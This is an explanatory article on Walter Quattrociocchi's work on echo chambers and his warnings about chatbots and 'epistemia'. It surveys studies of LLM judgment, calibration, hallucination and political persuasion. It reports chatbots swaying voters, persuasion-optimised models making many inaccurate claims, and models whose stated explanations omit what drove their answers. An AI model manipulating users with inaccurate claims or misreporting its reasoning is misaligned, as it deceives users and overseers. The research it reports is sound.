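# Walter Quattrociocchi's public warnings about generative AI and the information ecosystem

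## Up to 2025: echo chambers, confirmation bias and platform policy

Walter Quattrociocchi studies how information and misinformation spread online. He is Full Professor of Computer Science at Sapienza University of Rome, where he leads the Center for Data Science and Complexity for Society. He and his colleagues collect records of what very large numbers of people like, share and comment on, and look for patterns in who interacts with whom. According to his CV on Sapienza's website, he coordinated a round table on fake news in 2017 under Laura Boldrini, then president of Italy's Chamber of Deputies. He advised Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, from 2018 to 2020, and served on government expert groups on hate speech and Covid-19 data. His warnings about chatbots date from 2025 and grew out of a decade of work on social media.

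Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support one's existing beliefs. An echo chamber is a group in which people mostly encounter views like their own, which strengthens their beliefs. Polarization is the division of a public into camps that share few opinions or contacts. In Quattrociocchi's account, confirmation bias leads people to choose content that suits them, which puts them in echo chambers with others who chose the same, and this increases polarization.

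### What people pass on

Quattrociocchi became known for claiming that people share what fits the beliefs of their group, and that its truth matters much less. The early evidence came mostly from Facebook. *Science vs Conspiracy* (Bessi, Coletto and colleagues, 2015), which he co-wrote, studied 1.2 million people who read pages about mainstream science or about conspiracy theories such as chemtrails. The two readerships formed separate communities, and regular readers of conspiracy news kept more closely to their own material.

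A year later Michela Del Vicario, Quattrociocchi and others published *The spreading of misinformation online*, which he still cites as his prediction of what followed. According to *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the paper found that Facebook users clustered around "conspiracy" or "scientific" pages, shared material that fitted one narrative and ignored whatever conflicted with it. Users chose material with little regard for whether it was true. *Debunking in a world of tribes*, another study from this line of work, reported that they picked up items that matched their beliefs even when these contained jokes and parody.

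People may sort themselves into echo chambers by choice, or a platform's ranking algorithm may sort them by showing them more of what they already watch or read. Bessi, Zollo and colleagues (2016), in *Users Polarization on Facebook and Youtube*, studied how 12 million users consumed the same videos on the two sites. Echo chambers formed on both, and the team concluded that the content was driving them, which attributed the effect mostly to users' choices. A larger comparison five years later attributed some of it to the platforms.

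### Four platforms compared

*The echo chamber effect on social media* (2021), which Quattrociocchi wrote with Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and two others, appeared in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. It compared Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated network where hate speech is widespread, using data covering more than 100 million pieces of content and over a million active users.

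The team first needed a definition of an echo chamber that a computer could apply. They gave each user a leaning x between −1 and +1, the average of the leanings c of the a items that the user had posted or liked:

x = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₐ) / a

On Twitter, Reddit and Gab, the items were links to news outlets, which the team placed on a left-to-right scale using ratings from the fact-checking organisation Media Bias/Fact Check. In the Facebook data on vaccines, the items were likes. A person who liked only posts from anti-vaccine pages scored +1, and one who liked only pro-vaccine posts scored −1. The team then built a network of contacts from follows on Twitter, replies on Reddit, and comments under the same post on Facebook and Gab. Under this definition, an echo chamber requires both polarized opinions and homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves.

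To measure homophily, Cinelli and colleagues compared each user's leaning with the average leaning of that user's contacts. They also used a simulation from epidemiology, in which one user starts out "infected" with a piece of information, passes it to contacts with a fixed probability and eventually stops spreading it. In an echo chamber, the people it reaches should have leanings similar to the first user's.

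| Platform and topic | Users | Share with a known leaning | Pattern in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, abortion | 7,401 | 95% | Like-minded clusters across the whole range of opinion |
| Facebook, vaccines | 221,758 | 100% | Like-minded clusters, some with very strong leanings |
| Reddit, politics | 240,455 | 15% | One community, leaning left |
| Gab, all topics | 165,162 | 13% | One community, leaning right |

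In the simulation, information on Facebook and Twitter mostly reached people whose leaning was similar to the sender's. On Reddit and Gab, the sender's leaning made no difference to who received it. Cinelli and colleagues suggested that the effect may be absent on those two networks, or that each may be a single echo chamber and the data cover only what happens inside it.

Because the topics differed between platforms, Cinelli and colleagues repeated the comparison on general news, for Facebook and Reddit only. Facebook users again split by leaning, while on Reddit even people with more extreme views tended to interact with the majority. They linked the difference to the feed, which users can adjust on Reddit but not on Facebook or Twitter.

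That explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it. The platforms differ in many ways besides their feeds, including who joins them, and the design does not isolate the algorithm's effect. The Reddit findings cover only the 15 to 20 percent of users whose leaning the team could work out. On Facebook, the team inferred both a user's leaning and a user's contacts from activity on the same labelled pages, so anyone who visits only anti-vaccine pages will almost automatically appear to have like-minded contacts.

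### How common are echo chambers?

Other researchers had questioned the effects of echo chambers and even their existence. Cinelli and colleagues argued that the dispute persisted partly because so few studies compared platforms. Hartmann and colleagues, who reviewed 129 quantitative studies published up to the end of 2023, instead attribute much of it to differences in measurement. Of those studies, 76 supported the idea of echo chambers, 27 gave mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Researchers who looked for homophily in network data, as Quattrociocchi's group does, usually found echo chambers, while those who used surveys or looked at everything a person reads and watches, including newspapers and television, usually did not.

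Both groups can be right. Someone may discuss vaccines only with allies on Facebook and still watch the evening news.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the findings on the whole favour the hypothesis, but they warn that journals may prefer positive results and that researchers concentrated on Twitter and Facebook because data from those sites were available. Some of the supporting studies come from Quattrociocchi's former students, so the tally is only partly an independent check on his work.

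Whether echo chambers increase polarization matters more for Quattrociocchi's public argument, but the evidence for that is thinner. Most of the studies are correlational. Hartmann and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which Brendan Nyhan and others reduced the like-minded content that Facebook users saw during the 2020 US presidential election. The change had no measurable effect on polarization in beliefs or attitudes. The experiment covered only one election season, so it cannot rule out effects that build up over years, but it is evidence against the simple claim that a more mixed feed would make people less polarized.

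Other evidence fits the part of his account about readers' choices. A *Nature* study tracked about 1,000 people around the US elections of 2018 and 2020, and found that how much partisan or unreliable news they encountered through Google depended more on what they looked for than on what the search engine showed them. The Science Media Centre lists his reaction to the study on its page *Walter Quattrociocchi*.

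His group has moved from studying echo chambers within a platform to studying whole platforms. In a 2025 report by the Ordine dei Giornalisti, the Italian Order of Journalists, Anita Bonetti and Quattrociocchi describe his centre's study of 126 million links that almost six million users shared on nine platforms. Fringe sites such as Gab and Parler differed clearly from mainstream ones, with more unreliable content and far more uniform politics. Bonetti and Quattrociocchi call such sites "echo platforms", a term that builds on the second interpretation of the 2021 Gab result.

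### Why he doubts corrections

If people choose information that fits their beliefs, a correction will mostly reach those who already agree with it. In *When fake news dismantles public dialogue*, a June 2018 interview with Andrea Capocci for the newspaper *il manifesto*, Quattrociocchi said that fighting fake news with patient, documented rebuttals was useless. He said that only one in twelve of the 54 million Facebook users his group studied engaged with contradicting voices, and that rebuttals push believers into more radical positions.

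*Dealing with digital misinformation*, an overview of this research, gives a more striking figure than he did. Of 9,790,906 users who had settled on conspiracy content, only 117,736, or 1.2 percent, ever commented on a debunking post. Users on the science side left two thirds of the likes on those posts, so the corrections largely reached people who already agreed with them, at least on Facebook in those years. The data support the claim about radicalisation less well. People who comment on debunking posts are unusual to begin with, so what they do next is weak evidence of how a correction would affect everybody else. A count of comments also misses people who read a correction and said nothing.

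He was much less sure what to do instead. He told Capocci that nobody really knew which method worked best, and that "perhaps the key lies in showing empathy with the interlocutor". He reasoned that a conspiracy theory eases anxiety about the outside world and so makes sense to the person who holds it, but he offered no evidence that empathy changes minds. He thought that people who present science as a totem were doing something similar, and he accused the elites of responding to the whole problem with a "classist attitude".

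### "Still in 2017"

Seven years later, Quattrociocchi had a firmer proposal and was less patient when he spoke at the conference "Defending Democracy: The Battlefield of Truth" in Skopje, North Macedonia, on 8 October 2025. CIVIL (2025), which hosted the event, quotes him among the speakers on the opening panel, which was about Ukraine and the future of Europe. The advance programme, CIVIL's *International Conference "Defending Democracy"* (2025), lists the Hotel Continental as the panel's venue.

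In CIVIL's *Quattrociocchi* (2025), Quattrociocchi complained that the discussion of misinformation "feels like we're still in 2017", a contest between fake news and real news. Another panel member, the political scientist Olivier Védrine, had framed it this way when he called for "facts, only facts" and named Russia as the liar. Quattrociocchi did not deny that Russian propaganda exists, but he saw information overload as the root of the problem. Platforms earn money from engagement, bots amplify whatever gets a reaction, and people who cannot cope with the volume look for what they like and avoid the rest. He worried less about Europeans believing Moscow than about their losing trust in their own institutions, and he thought that talk of good against evil made polarization worse.

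He addressed his requests mainly to policymakers. He said he had joined a European Commission advisory group in 2016 and left because the Commission insisted on treating disinformation as a problem of journalism. He wants science to be a pillar of policymaking. He also wants "pre-bunking", which means showing people how manipulation works and how narratives compete for their attention before they meet a particular falsehood. He credits the idea to a project that his university ran with Cambridge and Harvard with British government funding, and he was pleased that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had come to prefer it to fact-checking. He gave no figures for how well it works.

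He was vaguer about platforms. He blamed their business model but proposed no rule to change it. He also did not ask for access to their data, although his research depends on it. The 2021 comparison used Facebook's interface for downloading data, and Twitter has since ended the free academic access that much of the field relied on. Hartmann and colleagues blame restricted access for the small number of studies on how platforms moderate and delete content.

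Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, vetted researchers can now also request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, *FAQs*, 2025). How much data they get will depend on how broadly authorities interpret the article, and Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale argue for a broad interpretation in *Seeing in the dark* (2026). Quattrociocchi has also worked with the companies directly, and his curriculum vitae lists small research grants from Google and Facebook in 2021 and a round table he chaired for Facebook in 2019.

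### What is left for journalists

His chapter with Bonetti for the Order of Journalists is his fullest statement on the press. Newspapers and broadcasters, they argue, no longer decide alone what the public talks about. A story spreads on social media when it resonates with a community, regardless of its source's standing, and a large following does not guarantee that a post will go viral. The rush to publish before competitors makes matters worse. In July 2024, popular accounts on X falsely named an Italian journalist, Marco Violi, as the man who had shot at Donald Trump, and several international news outlets published his picture before the denial reached them.

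Their best argument against relying on fact-checkers comes from research by Jennifer Allen and others in *Science*. In early 2021 the five most-read articles about vaccines on Facebook had misleading headlines, though some came from reputable sources. One, from the *Chicago Tribune*, reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a Covid-19 vaccination. Such articles increased vaccine hesitancy more than the plainly false posts that fact-checkers had flagged. A system that sorts true from false would have let the *Tribune* headline through, since nothing in it was false. This research supports Quattrociocchi's complaint in Skopje better than anything he cited there.

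Bonetti and Quattrociocchi ask whether a journalist should remain a fact-checker or take on a broader, more active role, and they clearly favour the second. They reject both nostalgia for the old press and giving in to the platforms' pursuit of engagement. They do not say what the broader role would involve, beyond news outlets "reinventing" themselves. They also leave open whether platforms should moderate strictly or permissively. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had just announced the end of its third-party fact-checking programme.

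### The arrival of ChatGPT

In all of this research, readers chose among items that someone had already posted. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, writes new text for each reader on request. Quattrociocchi ended his Skopje talk with this change, warning that people were starting to mistake fluent language for reliable information, a condition he calls epistemia.

ChatGPT and similar chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next word or part of a word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Developers train the model further so that people find its answers useful, and many chatbots can now also search the web or run other programs. But the basic training rewards likely continuations, which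 can be false. When a model produces a false statement as fluently as a true one, researchers call it a hallucination.

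## 2025 to early 2026: the claim that chatbots only simulate judgment

Quattrociocchi opens *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, his essay in Scientific American's May 2026 issue, by asking readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body. Patients assume that a doctor has studied anatomy and examined real bodies, but this one has only read millions of patient reports and learned in great detail how a diagnosis usually sounds. The explanations would be as fluent as any other doctor's, but he expects that patients who found out would stop trusting them. In his view, people who ask ChatGPT about their health or a legal problem are in the same position as this doctor's patients.

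Quattrociocchi thinks a large language model does not judge at all, even when its answer is right, because it links words to other words and has no access to what they refer to. He writes that models often give the same answers as people, but "for reasons that bear no resemblance to human reasoning". He bases this on experiments with moral dilemmas and, in a PNAS paper, with news sources.

### What the PNAS study measured

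*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) made two comparisons. In the larger one, six models rated 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3. Each model received the text of a site's homepage and an instruction that did not define "reliable". It also had to state the site's political leaning and give keywords explaining its rating. The team compared the results with the ratings of NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites on criteria such as corrections policy and ownership transparency. For 916 sites they also used Media Bias/Fact Check, the source of the political ratings in the 2021 echo chamber study.

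The models flagged between 85 and 97 percent of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did worse on reliable sites, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32 percent and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent. The models often agreed with Media Bias/Fact Check on more than 90 percent of the sites it rated high or low in credibility, but the same two models rejected about three quarters of those it rated in the middle.

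Among sites that NewsGuard considers reliable, the models also wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. The team checked this by repeatedly sampling 40 sites from each combination of political leaning and reliability. They suspect that extremist language and misinformation often occur together in the training text, and that this leads models to reject legitimate conservative outlets that share vocabulary with conspiracy sites. The keywords "trump", "biden" and "deep state" recur for sites the models called unreliable, which fits this explanation. The team does not conclude that the models are partisan. The comparison assumes that NewsGuard's ratings are correct.

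For the second comparison, the team brought 50 Italian adults with no training in fact-checking into a laboratory. Each chose five of six criteria for judging a news site and ranked them, then browsed six Italian sites, reading up to two articles on each. They scored each site on their chosen criteria and said whether it was reliable. A chain of software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. One agent chose the criteria, others downloaded pages and others scored them. People and agents had 27 sites in common.

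The essay describes 50 people and six LLMs rating news sources, giving the impression that they all followed the same procedure. But the only model that followed the participants' procedure was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was not one of the six. Loru and colleagues expected the result to hold for other models because the six had behaved alike, but they did not test this.

The essay also leaves out that the people's ratings showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The agents identified every unreliable site but were too harsh on the rest, and they rejected 77 percent of the sites that the people trusted. Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put ownership transparency in their top three, as a professional fact-checker might, while people often put it last and gave more weight to emotional language and the quality of the writing.

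In the essay, a human reader compares a headline with known facts, considers the source's record and asks whether the claim fits wider events. But the people in Quattrociocchi's own study seem to have relied heavily on style, which complicates his argument.

### Do different reasons mean no judgment?

Two editors can rank criteria differently and both still be judging, so a difference in criteria does not by itself show that one side isn't judging. The study has a particular problem where people and the model agree. When people put factual accuracy first, Loru and colleagues attribute this to deliberation, but when the model does the same, they attribute it to word associations. The experiment recorded the same choice in both cases, so the different explanations must rest on something other than those choices. The paper hedges its explanations with phrases such as "likely reflects", but the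 essay mostly omits such hedges.

The keywords are weak evidence too, because a model's stated reasons may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues pushed models towards certain answers, for instance by arranging the examples in the prompt so that the correct option was always "A". The models' written explanations almost never mentioned this. Keywords that look like word association therefore do not prove that word association produced the rating. Psychologists have long reported that people's explanations of their own choices can also miss the real causes.

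A smaller test in the PNAS paper is more informative. The team gave models only a site's web address and compared their F1 scores with those they got from the full homepage. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. With only the address, Gemini's score fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's only from 0.79 to 0.77. GPT's ratings evidently depended very little on the page's content, which supports Quattrociocchi's view that models recall associations instead of evaluating the material they are given. But the models recalled roughly the outlet's reputation, which is an expectation about a source, and the essay lists such expectations among the steps that LLMs "cannot carry out".

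A stronger test would put an invented story on a reputable outlet's page and see whether the rating changed. Two months after the PNAS paper, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) called for similar tests in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, to check whether a model's conclusions change when the facts do and whether it abstains when it should. Their own argument, however, rests mainly on how LLMs work.

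### Text generation as a random walk

They describe this word-by-word process as a random walk, a path made of random steps. Given the text so far, c, each item w in the model's vocabulary has a probability P(w | c). The model draws the next item according to these probabilities, and the finished answer is the path formed by the draws.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Turkey is". The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The temperature setting controls how strongly the program favours likely words. A temperature of 0.5 means squaring each probability and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

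| Next word | Basic probability | At temperature 0.5 | With an encyclopedia entry on Ankara in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Ankara | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Izmir | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In this example the most likely continuation, Istanbul, is false. It is larger and more famous than Ankara, and it might follow such phrases more often in the training text. The procedure does not mark Ankara as the true answer, and lowering the temperature makes Istanbul a more common answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that hallucination is the normal operation of such a system, which produces true statements when the likely words happen to match the facts or when something outside the model constrains it. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but in their words this "sharpens likelihood, not validity".

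This is a fair description of how the program chooses a word once it has the probabilities, but it leaves out how the model calculates them, which is where any knowledge would be. *Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) makes a related objection, that the probabilities depend on the whole context, which the model processes through many layers, and not on fixed links between words. This matters because, as the last column of the table shows, the same procedure gives the right answer almost every time once the prompt contains the relevant text. A person typing an email also produces one word after another, which doesn't show whether they understand the subject.

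The December paper divides human judgment into seven stages, pairs each with a stage of the LLM's processing, and calls the differences "fault lines".

| Fault line | People | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | start from the senses and social contact | start from text |
| Parsing | make sense of a whole situation | cut a string into tokens |
| Experience | draw on memories and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | draw on statistical associations |
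| Motivation | have emotions and goals | have no aims of their own |
| Causality | reason about causes and alternatives | depend on correlations |
| Metacognition | notice uncertainty and can withhold judgment | must always produce an output |
| Value | care about consequences and answer for them | predict text with nothing at stake |

Some of these differences hold almost by definition, since a program trained on text has no body and no childhood. But experiments can test the claims about causality and metacognition. Metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own knowledge, is the easiest to check.

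### Can a model tell what it knows?

The December paper argues that LLMs "lack metacognition entirely" and that a phrase like "I'm not sure" is only more text, with no internal measure of confidence behind it. In the essay, Quattrociocchi argues that models cannot recognise their own hallucinations because an LLM "cannot represent truth in the first place".

Some evidence supports him. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compared texts by LLMs, human experts and non-experts, and separated genuine signs of uncertainty from performed ones. Performed signs were about twice as dense in the LLM texts as in those of either human group. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* summarises work by Mirac Suzgun and others, who found that models systematically fail to distinguish belief from knowledge and fact, especially when a user speaks in the first person.

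But a model that expresses its confidence badly can still have information about how likely it is to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was correct. The larger models were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers they rated 70 percent likely to be right were right about 70 percent of the time. The team also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question correctly. This worked too, though the predictions were less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of task.

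Other researchers have looked inside the models. For *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark recorded the internal activity of LLaMA models as they processed true and false statements. A linear rule could separate the true statements from the false ones, and it often worked on topics it had not been fitted on. When the researchers shifted the activity along the direction the rule used, the models began to treat false statements as true. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Javier Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals for whether a model recognises a name, such as that of a film or an athlete. By strengthening these signals, they could make a chatbot decline questions about names it knew or invent facts about names it did not.

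These methods have limits. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that some earlier truth detectors failed on statements as simple as negations. A detector may also pick up what people commonly assert rather than what is true. Quattrociocchi could reasonably reply that any such signal comes from text and not from contact with the world. But that reply concerns the source of the information, and he has also denied that models have the information. His imaginary doctor, for example, might have learned from the reports which diagnoses tend to be unreliable.

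Tests of commercial models in autumn 2026 also count against the strong claim. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes the firm's AA-Omniscience test of factual knowledge, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and lets a model decline without penalty. The firm also reports how often a model that doesn't give a correct answer answers wrongly instead of declining. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from October, gives this rate as 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In November the firm measured 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

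A low rate proves little by itself, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1 percent. But Gemini 4 Carbon also had the best overall score on the test. If a model that could answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly declined at random, it would have to decline about 76 of the 100 to bring its rate down to 11 percent. That would leave it with roughly 14 correct answers, far too few for first place. So Carbon's refusals must depend, at least roughly, on what it does not know.

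The four models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all generate text by predicting tokens, yet their rates range from 4 to 59 percent, so prediction alone does not force a model to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and two colleagues argue that models guess because training and benchmarks reward a lucky guess over "I don't know". The December paper cites Kalai and Vempala's theorem on hallucination in support of its own argument.

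This evidence contradicts the general claim that chatbots "cannot represent truth." The practical warning still holds, because one of the strongest models available in November 2026 guessed more often than it declined to answer, and a reader cannot tell from an answer's tone whether it is a guess.

### What is epistemia?

Quattrociocchi's name for the resulting problem, "epistemia", has spread quickly. Treccani, the Italian encyclopedia publisher, lists it among its neologisms of 2026, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Epistemia, nuova malattia* (2026). Treccani's entry describes a comfortable illusion of knowledge that arises when fluent, coherent text from an LLM takes the place of reliable data. In the Corriere del Ticino column, Alessio Petralli adds that the word seems to be used almost only in Italian, which he checked partly by asking ChatGPT. Quattrociocchi hopes that Treccani will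 make it the word of the year, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Conference at La Sapienza in Rome*. Philosophers have begun to use the word too. Riesgo's *Epistemia* (2026), for example, treats it as a category for diagnosing how LLMs change knowledge.

Quattrociocchi's definitions of epistemia differ on where the problem lies. The essay calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". *Epistemia in the classroom* (Bini and Quattrociocchi, 2026) similarly traces it to "epistemic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. The abstract of the PNAS paper by Loru and colleagues, as given in Sapienza's repository, instead attributes to the models a tendency to confuse linguistic form with reliability. The December paper calls epistemia a structural condition that arises when organisations and individuals build such systems into their work, and denies that naive users alone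 explain it. In a Facebook post, Quattrociocchi points to both model and user, saying that epistemia arises where a mechanism blind to the world meets a user looking for knowledge rather than text.

The definition of epistemia affects what could count as evidence and which remedies might work. If epistemia is an error by readers, researchers can measure it by comparing how reliable people think an answer is with how reliable it is. Teaching and clearer signs of uncertainty could reduce it, and Quattrociocchi's advice to users to check what they read makes most sense on this view. Under the structural definition, epistemia persists even when a system's answers are accurate and well calibrated. No improvement in the model could therefore count against the theory, and the remedy would have to be rules about which decisions organisations may leave to a chatbot.

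The structural definition is also too broad. A patient who accepts a good doctor's diagnosis gets an answer without doing the work of judgment, but nobody calls that an illusion of knowledge, because the doctor has done the work. The test should be whether anyone has checked the answer before people act on it, which depends on how they use the model as well as on its design.

### The "Beyond Epistemia" critique

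Cabitza and Colombo develop this point in their article of July 2026. They accept Quattrociocchi's warning and agree that LLMs have no experience, purposes or responsibility. But they think he is wrong to compare a person who has a body, colleagues and institutions with a model without the search tools, interface and users that surround it in practice. They argue that much of the difference he finds follows from this choice.

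They also object to matching the stages one by one. The movement of a pen is necessary for writing a legal argument, but nobody would compare it with interpreting the argument and call the difference a fault line. And they think he idealises people, who also mistake correlation for cause and express too much confidence. The volunteers in the PNAS experiment, for example, could not tell good news sites from bad ones. Human knowledge is often reliable because written records, replication and review catch individual errors.

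Cabitza and Colombo argue that a tool can be part of a reliable practice without understanding anything, just as a telescope need not see as an astronomer does. They imagine two clinicians using the same model. One only asks it questions. The other uses a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, keeps them visibly separate from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. The second clinician must also verify and sign each statement before it enters the patient's record. The model works in much the same way in both cases, but the second arrangement makes the model's statements easier to check and leaves someone responsible for them.

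Quattrociocchi and colleagues had given part of an answer the previous December, when they wrote that search tools and external memory are only "partial mitigations" and can make things worse by making answers more persuasive while nobody clearly takes responsibility. Cabitza and Colombo reply that this verdict depends on looking for belief inside the model, and so leaves out how such tools change the practice around it. They add that many of the December paper's measures, including human review and disclosure of sources, fit their own account.

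They make the stronger case about what makes an answer trustworthy, but the December paper identifies a real weakness in their example. A hurried clinician may sign a fluent summary without reading the passages beside it, and the signature would then make an unchecked claim look checked. Both papers argue mainly from concepts, but the disagreement about added tools depends on how many of the model's errors the second clinician would catch and the first would miss, which researchers could measure.

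## 2025 to mid-2026: warnings about political opinion, courts and everyday use

Between October 2025 and July 2026, Quattrociocchi applied his argument to voters, judges and people who use chatbots at work or to follow the news. He could point to large experiments on voters, but he relied on reasoning and examples he had collected for judges and everyday users.

### How far can a chatbot move a voter?

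In December 2025, *Nature* and *Science* published two studies in which chatbots tried to change people's political opinions. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Quattrociocchi described both studies as methodologically strong and among the first to demonstrate epistemia empirically.

In the *Nature* study, Lin and others recruited 2,306 US citizens before the 2024 presidential election, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that about a third of the gain remained a month later. They estimate that political advertising shifts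 vote choices by less than one percentage point, though this is not directly comparable with a change in ratings. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved most. Likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Each model followed one of eight persuasion strategies, chosen at random. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation of about nine minutes. On average across conditions, the conversations moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence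 worked best, moving participants by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points.

The team also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made. They rated 81 percent as accurate, and found that each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But accuracy usually fell when they tried to make the models more persuasive. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen to maximize persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points. In such conversations, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

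### Volume or fluency?

Quattrociocchi concluded from these results that "the mechanism driving influence is not understanding, but volume and fluency". In his view, participants were persuaded by the quantity of arguments rather than their quality, and the truth of the claims hardly mattered.

Quattrociocchi was right about volume, which a later study tested directly. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes. Most returned after coaching sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

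| Human persuaders | Points gained over a neutral chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| The same coached debaters, against an AI held to human length and speed | 9.7 | 0.0 |

The AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to human length and speed. It still wrote fluently under those limits, so fluency alone gave it no advantage over a skilled human writer. Quattrociocchi had endorsed a commentator's view that chatbots are not "superhuman persuaders" in a psychological sense. They now beat champion debaters in text conversations, but for the reason he gave, that they supply so much information.

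The evidence for his claim about truth is weaker. He wrote that persuasiveness and truthfulness "diverge", and they did under several techniques. But among models given the same further training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. When the *Science* team told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo, who commented alongside Quattrociocchi, pointed out that neither study claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive.

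The experiments did not measure the quality of the arguments, so they cannot show that participants ignored it. Someone who hears ten relevant facts for the first time and changes their mind a little may have judged them sensibly. To show that people respond to the number of claims instead of judging them, researchers would have to add irrelevant claims to the conversations and see whether people changed their minds just as much.

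Volume also explains much less when the aim is to make people act. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the least effective at producing signatures. It raised the share by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the strategies. The chatbot mostly mobilised people who already supported the cause, a possibility Quattrociocchi does not consider in his comment.

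He expected the measured effects to be underestimates, because people outside a laboratory encounter AI text all day and may not notice it. The *Science* team was less sure, because they had paid their participants and doubted that many people would choose to hold long political conversations with a chatbot. However, participants could have left after two turns for the same fee, and on average they stayed for seven. Real campaigns also expose voters to opposing messages. These experiments can't show whether the effect outside the laboratory would be larger or smaller.

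### Do chatbots polarize the public?

Neither of the December studies shows that they do. The chatbots in the *Nature* study did more to win over a candidate's opponents than to strengthen supporters' views, but the researchers assigned them at random. If people choose chatbots that agree with them, as Quattrociocchi's account of social media would predict, the chatbots could mostly strengthen existing views, even if only slightly.

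Chatbots can also reduce polarization, at least briefly. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 US adults talk to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. They measured the gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties. The gap was about 11 percent smaller among people who talked to an agreeing chatbot from the other party than among those who talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own. It was also smaller when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them, mainly because they felt cooler towards that party. Almost all the effects had disappeared a month later. The comparison can't show whether an agreeing chatbot from their own party made people more polarized than no conversation would have.

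Quattrociocchi's group has also studied how well models imitate political users. For *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) built agents based on 1,186 real X users who had posted about the 2024 US election. Six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families replied to the same posts that the real users had replied to. Some agents received only the user's political leaning, while others received the user's biography and 30 earlier posts.

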